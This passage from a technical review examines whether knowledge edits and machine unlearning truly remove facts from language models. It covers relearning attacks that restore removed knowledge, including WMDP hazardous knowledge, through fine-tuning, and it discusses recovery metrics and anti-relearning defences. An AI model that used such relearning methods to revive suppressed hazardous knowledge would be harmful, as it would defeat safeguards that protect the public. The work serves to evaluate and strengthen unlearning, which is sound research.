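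Switching off the most active of these heads reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer also remained more likely than the new one in the other five combinations of model and method. The researchers then split each head's output matrix into directions called singular vectors and removed the 10% that contributed most to the old answer, which lowered its probability from 61.4% to 48.6%. In a model that had gone through unlearning, removing the same share lowered it from 54.0% to 29.0%.

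Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and directions encode the original knowledge. However, every opening text points to the old answer, and most state it outright, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. A control could use opening texts that give a third answer. If a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle answered "London" after a text that repeats "London", its return to "Seattle" after a text that repeats "Seattle" would be weak evidence that its weights still hold the old fact. A fairer test would use text about the Space Needle's history that never names a city.

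Holmov and colleagues found that later attention layers strengthened the new answer, while Xie and colleagues found that they strengthened the old one. The findings are compatible because the first study used plain prompts and the second added text that favoured the old answer. Together they fit competition between the two answers better than erasure of the old one, with later attention layers helping to determine which answer the model gives.

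### Producing an answer and recognising it

Gu and colleagues give an example of surface compliance, the mismatch they found between answers to direct and multiple-choice questions. A model edited to say that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" gives that answer when asked directly, but picks its original answer, "New Gods", from a list of options.

They also found that probabilities can hide the problem. After 1,000 edits with RLEdit, the new answer's log-probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old one's, which corresponds to being about 3,500 times as likely. The model gave the exact new answer to 72.5% of direct questions but chose it in only 41.9% of multiple-choice questions. With AlphaEdit, both rates were just under 80%, so not all editing methods produce surface compliance.

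AlphaEdit's edits were still easy to override. When the researchers added passages supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new answer in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. Gu and colleagues suggest that editing mainly weakens the old answer instead of precisely replacing it.

Multiple-choice tests also measure output, so they can't directly show whether the memory has changed. But the old answer's return shows that the model can still choose it over the other options.

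In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied a similar split with invented facts, such as a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on 150 facts, each in ten wordings. They then tested generation, in which the model names the cure, and verification, in which it judges whether a proposed cure is right. The verification score counted both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model couldn't do well by always answering yes.

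When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the model's ability to generate the inserted facts collapsed, but its ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model that can no longer name the cure may still recognise it, so failing to produce an answer doesn't mean the association is gone. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

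The researchers also updated the invented facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences. The models then produced the new answer but often still classified the old one as correct, which Davidson and colleagues call a multi-verse state. The two answers did not necessarily conflict, because a disease can have two cures and the new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. Classifying both answers as correct would be a clearer contradiction for a relation that allows only one, such as the year a company was founded. The results come from full fine-tuning, so they may not apply to ROME or MEMIT.

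A model that accepts both answers may do so because the two compete, or because it accepts any plausible answer. Testing a third answer that the model never learned would rule out the second explanation. Davidson and colleagues made a similar comparison using the weekly Billboard music chart. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song that had held that position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks caused about as many errors as songs from earlier weeks. Outdated answers can't explain the errors with later weeks, so some of the effect is probably confusion between nearby dates. GPT 5.4 made more errors with earlier weeks, which fits the multi-verse account better.

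### Undoing an edit

If the old answer survives an edit, undoing the edit might restore the model completely. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this on CounterFact by editing a fact and then making a second edit with the two answers swapped. The table shows the results after the second edit and the neighbourhood score before it.

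| Model and method | Old answer preferred (%) | Old answer preferred in paraphrases (%) | Neighbourhood score, before → after undoing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.9 | 96.1 | 75.6 → 78.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 98.9 | 96.2 | 77.0 → 78.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 97.9 | 79.0 → 83.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.7 | 98.3 | 81.3 → 83.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 99.5 | 10.2 → 99.3 |

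After the edit is undone, the model prefers the old answer almost every time, but that doesn't mean it has returned to its original state. The tables don't give the unedited models' scores, but Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J allow a rough comparison. Their unedited model preferred the old answer in about 84% of direct prompts and 81% of paraphrases, and its neighbourhood score was 83.0%. Undoing a ROME or MEMIT edit brought the neighbourhood score close to that level, but the model then preferred the old answer more often than the unedited model had.

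Fine-tuning overshot much further. Its neighbourhood score after the undo was 99.3%, about 16 points above the unedited model's. If the edited fact is a French actress's mother tongue, the neighbourhood prompts ask about other native speakers of French. Training the model on "French" again probably made it more likely to give that answer for all of them. The undo also moved the model's general predictions further from the original. In the median case, perplexity was 2.1% above the original after the edit and 7.9% above it after the undo.

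About four in every 1,000 ROME edits made the model collapse, and undoing them with a second edit didn't reliably repair it. MEMIT caused no collapses. Four ROME edits caused collapses in both models. For the two about the twin cities of Chicago and of Moscow, perplexity fell after the second edit but stayed extremely high. For the two about the locations of places called Arthur and Bay, it rose further. Caddeo and colleagues suspect that geographical relations spread changes to other facts. However, all four subjects are also single words at the start of the prompt, which could matter as much as the relation.

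These results can't show that the old association survived the first edit, because the second edit teaches it again, and the same method can insert an answer the model has never known. Evidence of survival would have to come from how easily the association can be restored. If restoring "Seattle" took fewer training steps or a smaller weight change than inserting an equally plausible new answer, the model had probably kept something of the original association. Relearning experiments on unlearned models need a similar comparison whenever the relearning data contain the removed answers.

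### From a trace to a usable fact

A trace in the weights can be too weak to matter in ordinary use. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the facts for which the model failed every question still kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability. If an answer has a probability of 1%, asking 100 times has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, but the user would have to pick it out from 99 or so other replies. The model might help with this if it reliably accepted the right answer and rejected the others, but not if it accepts both old and new answers.

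Holmov and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both examine hidden states with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into word probabilities as if it were the model's final state. An answer that is readable halfway through the model may have no influence on the output, since later layers can leave it unused or cancel it. Removing the relevant component and measuring the change in the output is better evidence, but if the answer was in the prompt, the component may only have been passing it on.

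A successful mask shows that the remaining weights can produce the old answer once someone has altered the model. An ordinary user has no access to the weights, and no experiment has shown that prompts can recover the same answers without containing them. The mask could help a defender who suspects ROME edits but doesn't know which facts an attacker changed. The defender could make thousands of edits to a clean copy of the same model, train a mask on them and apply it to the suspect model. The mask would also reverse many legitimate edits, and about a fifth to a third of the malicious ones might survive.

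Researchers would need to ask about a lost fact in many natural ways, without naming the answer, to find out whether ordinary use could recover it. If the inserted fact was that the Space Needle is in Paris, they could ask for directions there from the airport, the local currency or the nearest river, and sample several replies to each question. They would also ask a copy of the model that had the same later training but never learned the inserted fact. If the first model mentioned Paris no more often than the copy, the association would be out of reach for users, even if a mask or a probe could still find it.

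## Unlearning: measuring how easily removed knowledge returns

Unlearning is meant to remove a fact deliberately, unlike later training, which can make a fact inaccessible by accident. A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model again to check whether the fact returns. Anyone who downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it for a new task could unintentionally restore the fact in the same way.

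### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction, $F$, is the share of the removed performance that relearning brings back:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{relearned}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 0.64 on questions about a topic. Unlearning lowers the score to 0.28, a drop of 0.36, and relearning raises it to 0.55, a gain of 0.27. $F$ is therefore 0.27/0.36, or 0.75.

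Like normalised retention, $F$ is unstable when its denominator is small, so studies should publish all three scores alongside $F$. $F$ can also exceed 1 if the fine-tuning teaches the model something new about the topic or the question format.

### The score of a model that never learned the facts

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the removed data. The right comparison is therefore a model retrained from scratch without those data. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but notes that it is rarely practical. Retraining is expensive, and a developer may not have the original data or know which documents the model learned a particular fact from.

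The retrained model shows what a model without the facts would score, which is often above zero. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed facts about real people from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which then scored 0% on multiple-choice questions about them. Fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions raised the score to 33.3%. The original score was 91.9%, so $F$ is 0.36. But with four options per question, a model without the facts would score 25% by guessing, and measured from that baseline the recovery would be only 0.12. A score of 0% suggests that the model was avoiding the right answers, which probably required recognising them.

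The retrained model also shows how much the relearning data teach. Suppose it receives the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model in the invented example, which ended at 0.55. If the retrained model reaches 0.52, the fine-tuning data taught nearly everything and the recovery means little. If it reaches only 0.31, the unlearned model must have kept something. A matched recovery fraction includes this comparison:

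$$F_{\text{matched}} = \frac{S_{\text{unlearned, then tuned}} - S_{\text{retrained, then tuned}}}{S_{\text{original, then tuned}} - S_{\text{retrained, then tuned}}}$$

$F_{\text{matched}}$ is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than a model retrained without the facts, and 1 if it does as well as the original model, which never unlearned them. For example, suppose the unlearned model scores 0.55 and the original model scores 0.65 after the same fine-tuning. $F_{\text{matched}}$ is then 0.24/0.34, or 0.71, if the retrained model scores 0.31, but only 0.03/0.13, or 0.23, if the retrained model scores 0.52.

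Researchers can test unlearning with invented facts to avoid the compute needed for retraining. They fine-tune a model on the facts and then try to remove them, using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference that was not trained on them. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, takes this approach with 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors.

### Four kinds of relearning data

Suppose a developer has removed the locations of 100 landmarks, including the Space Needle, from a model. The result of a relearning test depends on what is in the fine-tuning data.

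| Relearning data | Example | What correct answers about the Space Needle could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The removed facts | All 100 locations | The old knowledge returned, or the data taught it again |
| Part of the removed facts | 50 locations, without the Space Needle's | The old knowledge returned, if the locations can't be guessed from one another |
| Related text | An article on how engineers build towers | The old knowledge returned, if the text doesn't give the answer away |
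| Unrelated text | Recipes | The old knowledge returned without any help from the content |

Retraining a model on the removed facts can show only how quickly it relearns them. If the unlearned model needs 20 steps to answer correctly again and a model that never knew the answers needs 60, the difference suggests that some of the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps is hard to interpret without that second model. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. Testing only on facts absent from the relearning data avoids both problems, because the fine-tuning cannot have taught them directly.

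Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, introduced the study of benign relearning, in which harmless data that don't contain the answers bring removed knowledge back. In one experiment, they taught a small model, Phi-1.5, about TOFU's fictitious authors and then made it unlearn ten of them. The relearning data covered the same ten authors but left out one book by each. Afterwards the model could again name the missing books, such as *Le Petit Sultan*, a title it could hardly have guessed. In another experiment, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels recovered the name "Hermione Granger" from passages that contained neither word. After light unlearning, more than 70% of attempts succeeded in both experiments, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

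The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning on related text brings removed knowledge back. They took Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and removed hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. They then fine-tuned the model on general, publicly available information that didn't answer the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for unlearning with LoRA.

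| Unlearning method | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

Gradient ascent uses reverse training alone, and gradient difference combines it with training on a retain set. NPO also trains against the forgotten answers, but its objective is designed to damage the model less. Models unlearned with each method recovered more than four fifths of the lost score. Some of that recovery may be restored fluency, since an unlearned model's answers could be close to gibberish and the grader would mark any coherent, relevant answer higher. The recovered book titles are better evidence that knowledge returned, because a fluent model that had never seen them could not produce them.

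### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger turned the idea of relearning from part of the removed facts into a general test. They applied unlearning to a large set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them (628 multiple-choice questions in each run) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The facts had to be independent, so that learning some of them wouldn't help a model guess the rest.

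They also give an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the weights and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is zero if the weights would have the same statistical distribution whichever answer was true. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but after successful unlearning the weights should have the same distribution as if it had been founded in 1949. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so the held-out test estimates a lower bound on it. High accuracy shows that information remained, but low accuracy may only mean that the fine-tuning failed to recover it.

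The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts the model's activations. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Three of their datasets covered facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and a filtered version of WMDP. On all three datasets, fine-tuning brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to at least 88% of the original model's.

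This 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Tuning both models is a useful control because the unlearning used ordinary sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, a format that fine-tuning can teach. But the ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the recovered share to 0.81. With an original score of 50%, it would be 0.76. The conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights holds after this correction.

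The results differed on a fourth dataset, which contained random birthdays for invented people. The researchers first taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning. RMU still left most of this information recoverable, but the ratio was below 35% for the gradient difference and wrong answers methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same recovery fine-tuning. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, a ratio just under 35% is close to what complete removal would give.

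Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but their result suggests that unlearning may work much better on the invented facts in benchmarks such as TOFU than on the pretrained knowledge that developers want to remove. Invented facts do make it easier to compare an unlearned model with one that never knew the answers.

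To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model known to hide it. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers until accuracy reached 98%, then froze those layers and used the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on part of them brought it back to 83%. The model therefore regained 48 of the 63 percentage points it had lost, a recovery fraction of 0.76. Recovery was complete when compared with the birthdays the model was supposed to keep, because accuracy on those had fallen to 82%.

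An unlearning method might pass this test without removing the facts if it hid each one in a different way, because reviving some would not revive the others. The test also works only for separate facts, and there is no obvious way to divide a skill such as programming into independent parts.

### Why harmless text can restore knowledge

Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word in the passage to be forgotten, given the words before it. Hu and colleagues suggest that this leaves the links between the words in place, so relearning the start of a passage can bring back the rest. They tested the idea on a Llama 2 model that had memorised lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model again produced "Mark" after "Anthony"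 in all the tests when the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

Less closely related text had a weaker effect. Lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. This suggests that text restores more of the removed knowledge when its topic is closer to that knowledge. BLUR can be used to test this with text at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes Harry, the middle level covers wizards and magic, and the least relevant is Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text.

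Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared syntax matters more than a shared topic in recovering removed knowledge. In BLUR, more relevant text had led to more recovery, but the three sets of text differed in size. One pass through a larger set took more training steps, so the effect of relevance was mixed with the effect of the amount of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave each set the same number of steps and used its best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler text did about as well as the other two sets.

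They then compared topic and syntax directly in a Llama 2 model that had unlearned ten of TOFU's authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but for different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, the researchers counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other:

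$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set with the same authors. The set with the same wording restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on that set restored names, while the set with the same authors restored none.

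This seems to happen because unlearning suppresses the wording of the answers more than the facts in them. The answers all begin with nearly the same words ("The full name of the fictitious author born in ...") and differ mainly in the name at the end. During unlearning, the model's loss rose faster on the shared words than on the names. Fine-tuning on other authors then restores the shared words, and the model completes them with the old name.

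The two relearning sets also differ in direction. The questions about the same authors contain their names, but they train the model to recall a birthplace from a name. The test and the set with matching syntax both require recalling a name from a birthplace. Part of that set's advantage may therefore come from practising recall in the tested direction. A set of very differently worded questions that asked for other authors' names would separate the effect of direction from that of syntax.

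Other results from BLUR also suggest that the effects of unlearning depend on surface features of the prompt. Unlearned models answer an ordinary question less well when it is joined to one about a forgotten topic. Some also start to fail mathematics questions when a keyword from the forgotten topic replaces one of the wrong options.

If fixed wording causes the problem, unlearning with varied wording should help. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in the forget set before running gradient ascent. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on the matching questions no longer restored any names. The model was also less damaged, scoring an average of 0.31 instead of 0.16 on retained authors, so greater damage can't explain why the names didn't return. But 0.31 is still low, and the experiment used invented facts, which may be easier to remove.

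### Models too damaged to relearn

A low recovery fraction is a good sign only if the model still works. If unlearning has broken the model, brief fine-tuning will restore little of what it knew, including the removed knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found this problem in three of the 11 methods they tested for relearning.

TRIAGE measures how far unlearning has changed a model's sensitivity to three kinds of text: the material to forget, closely related material to keep, and general text. For a collection $C$ of texts, the sensitivity of weight $i$ is

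$$s_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on a text $x$. A weight has high sensitivity if a small change to it would alter the loss a great deal. TRIAGE calculates these values before and after unlearning and reports the size of the difference as a percentage of the original. Well-targeted unlearning should cause a large shift on the material to forget and a small one on everything else.

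The researchers unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then gave every version the same amount of relearning.

| Unlearning methods | Shift on general text (%) | Accuracy regained by relearning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

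Gradient ascent and gradient difference, the methods in the last row, left models that could no longer process ordinary language. Gradient ascent had increased perplexity on general text about a thousandfold, and gradient difference about a hundredfold. The large drop in accuracy and small recovery make these methods look the most robust, but because the models were so damaged, these results don't show whether the hazardous knowledge was still there.

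Models unlearned with the methods in the first row also regained almost no accuracy, but only because those methods had lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by less than 1%. With so little to restore, the recovery fraction is meaningless.

The number of points regained also understates how fully accuracy recovered for the methods in between. The paper describes gradient ascent as reducing accuracy on the forget set to chance, a relative drop of 55.1%. If chance is 25%, the original accuracy was about 56%. RMU's relative drop of 48.4% would then have left accuracy at about 29%, and relearning added 27.4 points, for a recovery fraction of about 1. The same calculation gives about 1 for Adaptive-RMU. DPO had lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, so even a complete recovery would look small in points.

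Ataee and Triantafillou report that models with a larger sensitivity shift on the forget set showed more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a method that hardly changes the model removes nothing that could return. A study can detect collapse without measuring sensitivity. The shift on general text agreed closely with the loss of general accuracy, so an ordinary capability test or a perplexity check would identify the same models. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by limiting how much retained accuracy a method may lose.

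### Models that have stopped learning

A model can also resist relearning simply because it has become hard to teach anything new, even if its existing knowledge is intact and it passes every capability test. Li and colleagues show how defences against relearning can cause this and propose update-matched unlearning to avoid it.

Such a defence rehearses the attack before the developer releases the model. It fine-tunes a copy on the removed answers and records the resulting weight change, $\Delta$. It then trains the model to keep the answers suppressed even after adding $\Delta$, without disturbing its predictions on retained data. In simplified form, with $\theta$ for the weights, the training minimises

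$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\theta + \Delta}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on retained data, $p$, differ from those of a reference model, $q$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises this difference. If the reference is the model from before the update, the term penalises every change that $\Delta$ makes, including ordinary learning, so the model can reduce the penalty by becoming less responsive to training. Update-matched unlearning adds the same $\Delta$ to the reference, so the changes common to both models cancel and the term penalises only the defence's side effects.

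The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, starting from gradient difference. The relearning score is the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones on 90% of the forget set, after fine-tuning on the other 10%. The last column gives accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task, sorting news articles by subject.

| Defence | Relearning score (lower is better) | New-task accuracy (%) |
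|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Reference before the update, λ = 1 | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| Update-matched reference, λ = 1 | 25.0 | 85.2 |
| Reference before the update, λ = 3 | 9.7 | 74.4 |
| Update-matched reference, λ = 3 | 11.3 | 84.6 |

The pre-update reference with $\lambda = 3$ gave the lowest relearning score, but new-task accuracy ended 7.7 points below that of the undefended model. With the update-matched reference, the relearning score was almost as low and new-task accuracy was more than 10 points higher.

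The lowest relearning scores, near 10, may mean that the defence has trained the model to give broken answers once somebody fine-tunes it, not that the model lacks the knowledge. With $\lambda = 3$, the score was about 18 before relearning under either reference and fell afterwards, so training on correct answers about the authors made the other answers worse. TOFU's correct answers repeat much of the question, so even a model with no knowledge of the authors should produce some of the same wording.

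The forget set was also small, with 40 questions and answers, so the attack trained on four and the test used at most 36. The results are more convincing as a whole, because the defence reduced relearning for gradient difference, RMU and a third method in both models and on both benchmarks, by an average of 28.8 points. New-task accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points. Li and colleagues used news classification to choose which version of each model to keep, which could have inflated that score, but accuracy also rose on three tasks not used in that choice. The defence is far from complete, though. With RMU on TOFU, it lowered the Llama model's relearning score only from 88.0 to 52.3.

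### The worst case over learning rates and doses

The result of a relearning test depends on how intensively the tester retrains the model. This table uses invented numbers to extend the example in which the model originally scored 0.64 and scored 0.28 after unlearning.

| Learning rate | 10 steps | 40 steps | 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
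| High | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

A study that ran only 10 steps at the low rate would report an $F$ of 0.03, while one that ran 160 steps at the high rate would report −0.06 because training that hard damages the model. The largest value, 0.75, is what matters for security, because an attacker can try all nine settings and keep the best model. A single success also shows that the knowledge was still in the model.

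Real recovery curves also rise and fall. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery success dropped after about 40 relearning steps, regardless of how long the unlearning had lasted. The best learning rate also differs between models, especially when a defence is designed to obstruct fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful content. By searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model.

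Taking a maximum inflates the result, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger chose among six learning rates and six training lengths using the same held-out questions that they reported on. This effect can add about six points. The model that had never learned the birthdays reached a best accuracy of 31.2%, although guessing among four options should give 25%. A fair test therefore includes the same search on the comparison model. It can also use half of the held-out facts to choose the settings and the other half to compute the reported score.

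The search should also cover question formats. Hu and colleagues found that relearning easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions but hardly affected its ability to complete sentences. Testing only sentence completion would have made the unlearning look robust.

For a developer who worries about accidental recovery, the typical recovery across common fine-tuning tasks is more relevant than the maximum, because most people who adapt a model use ordinary settings on ordinary data. In experiments by Li and colleagues, even training on news classification slightly raised the undefended model's score on forgotten TOFU answers, from 19.3 to 22.2.

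### Unlearning by substituting an answer

If a developer tries to make a model unlearn that the Space Needle is in Seattle by training it to answer Paris, Paris becomes an inserted fact, and retraining the model on Seattle exposes that fact to conflicting data. The same experiment can therefore measure how much of the old answer returns and how much of the substitute remains.

A model can lose substitute answers without recovering the original ones. Suppose a model gives the right city for 90 of 100 landmarks and the substitute city for 2. After substitution, it gives the right city for 5 and the substitute for 92. After relearning, it gives the right city for 40, the substitute for 45, and some other answer for 15. The recovery fraction is 35/85, or 0.41, and the normalised retention of the substitutes is 43/90, or 0.48. Reporting only the lost substitutes would count the 15 other answers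 as if the old knowledge had returned.

Relearning is strictly a conflict attack only if the training data contain the old answer to the question being tested. If the model trains on the true locations of 50 landmarks and is tested on the other 50, nothing in the data contradicts the substitutes being tested. If the old answers still return, the model has probably lost a general tendency to give substitutes. The ConflictEdit experiments showed how easily a second edit displaces a first one, but the second edit supplies the new answer directly, so the experiments can't show whether an old answer would return without being supplied.

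In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether substitution lasts longer if it changes the right part of the model. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained the models to give one of the two wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, and varied which parts of the model could change.

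Output-based localisation, such as the causal tracing used to choose ROME's layers, selects the components that most affect the final answer. Fact-lookup localisation looks for where the model first retrieves the fact. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Accuracy rose steeply between the second layer and the seventh or eighth, so they trained only the feed-forward parts of those layers. They expected output-based methods to select later components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so training those components would leave the fact itself in place.

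After the edits, they fine-tuned each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with output-based localisation recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for fact lookup. These figures appear, from the paper's charts, to be accuracy on the held-out athletes. If so, the output-based result is about 30 points above the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. The fact-lookup result is below 33%, so the substitute sports must still have been influencing those models' answers.

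The experiment is better evidence against output-based localisation than for fact lookup. Training all the feed-forward layers, the whole model, or randomly chosen components gave results that the paper calls competitive with fact lookup, so much of the benefit may come from not restricting the edit to the wrong components. The samples were also small. When the researchers edited facts about 16 athletes, each test used only eight athletes, though they averaged the results over two edit sizes and three models. They used only one relearning procedure, with 20 steps, so the 20% may not be the worst case.

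A related experiment made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player without teaching them a different sport. The table shows how often they still answered "basketball", along with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Parts of the model trained | Same prompt as in training (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (output-based) | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
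| Causal tracing (output-based) | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" to the prompt used in training, yet it chose the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The classifiers gave similar results for the edited athletes. After output-based edits, they could still detect the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while fact-lookup edits left the least trace of it. Training the whole model did nearly as well as fact lookup on multiple choice, which again suggests that output-based methods select the wrong parts of the model to edit.

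The choice of facts can make a relearning test useless. In one task, Guo and colleagues edited a model to say that every player of one sport played golf. Fine-tuning on half of the players restored the right answer for all the others, whichever part of the model had been edited. Because the right answer was the same for every player, the model could infer it without remembering any individual player, and the researchers rightly discard the result.

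The other task used CounterFact, whose facts have many different answers. No version of the model regained more than 7% accuracy on the held-out facts. Guo and colleagues conclude that the relearning was too weak to test whether the edits had removed the old answers. They had chosen facts that the original models knew well, and changing where the edit was made had little effect on recovery. Repeating the test over a range of learning rates and training lengths, with an unedited model for comparison, would show whether stronger fine-tuning can bring the answers back.
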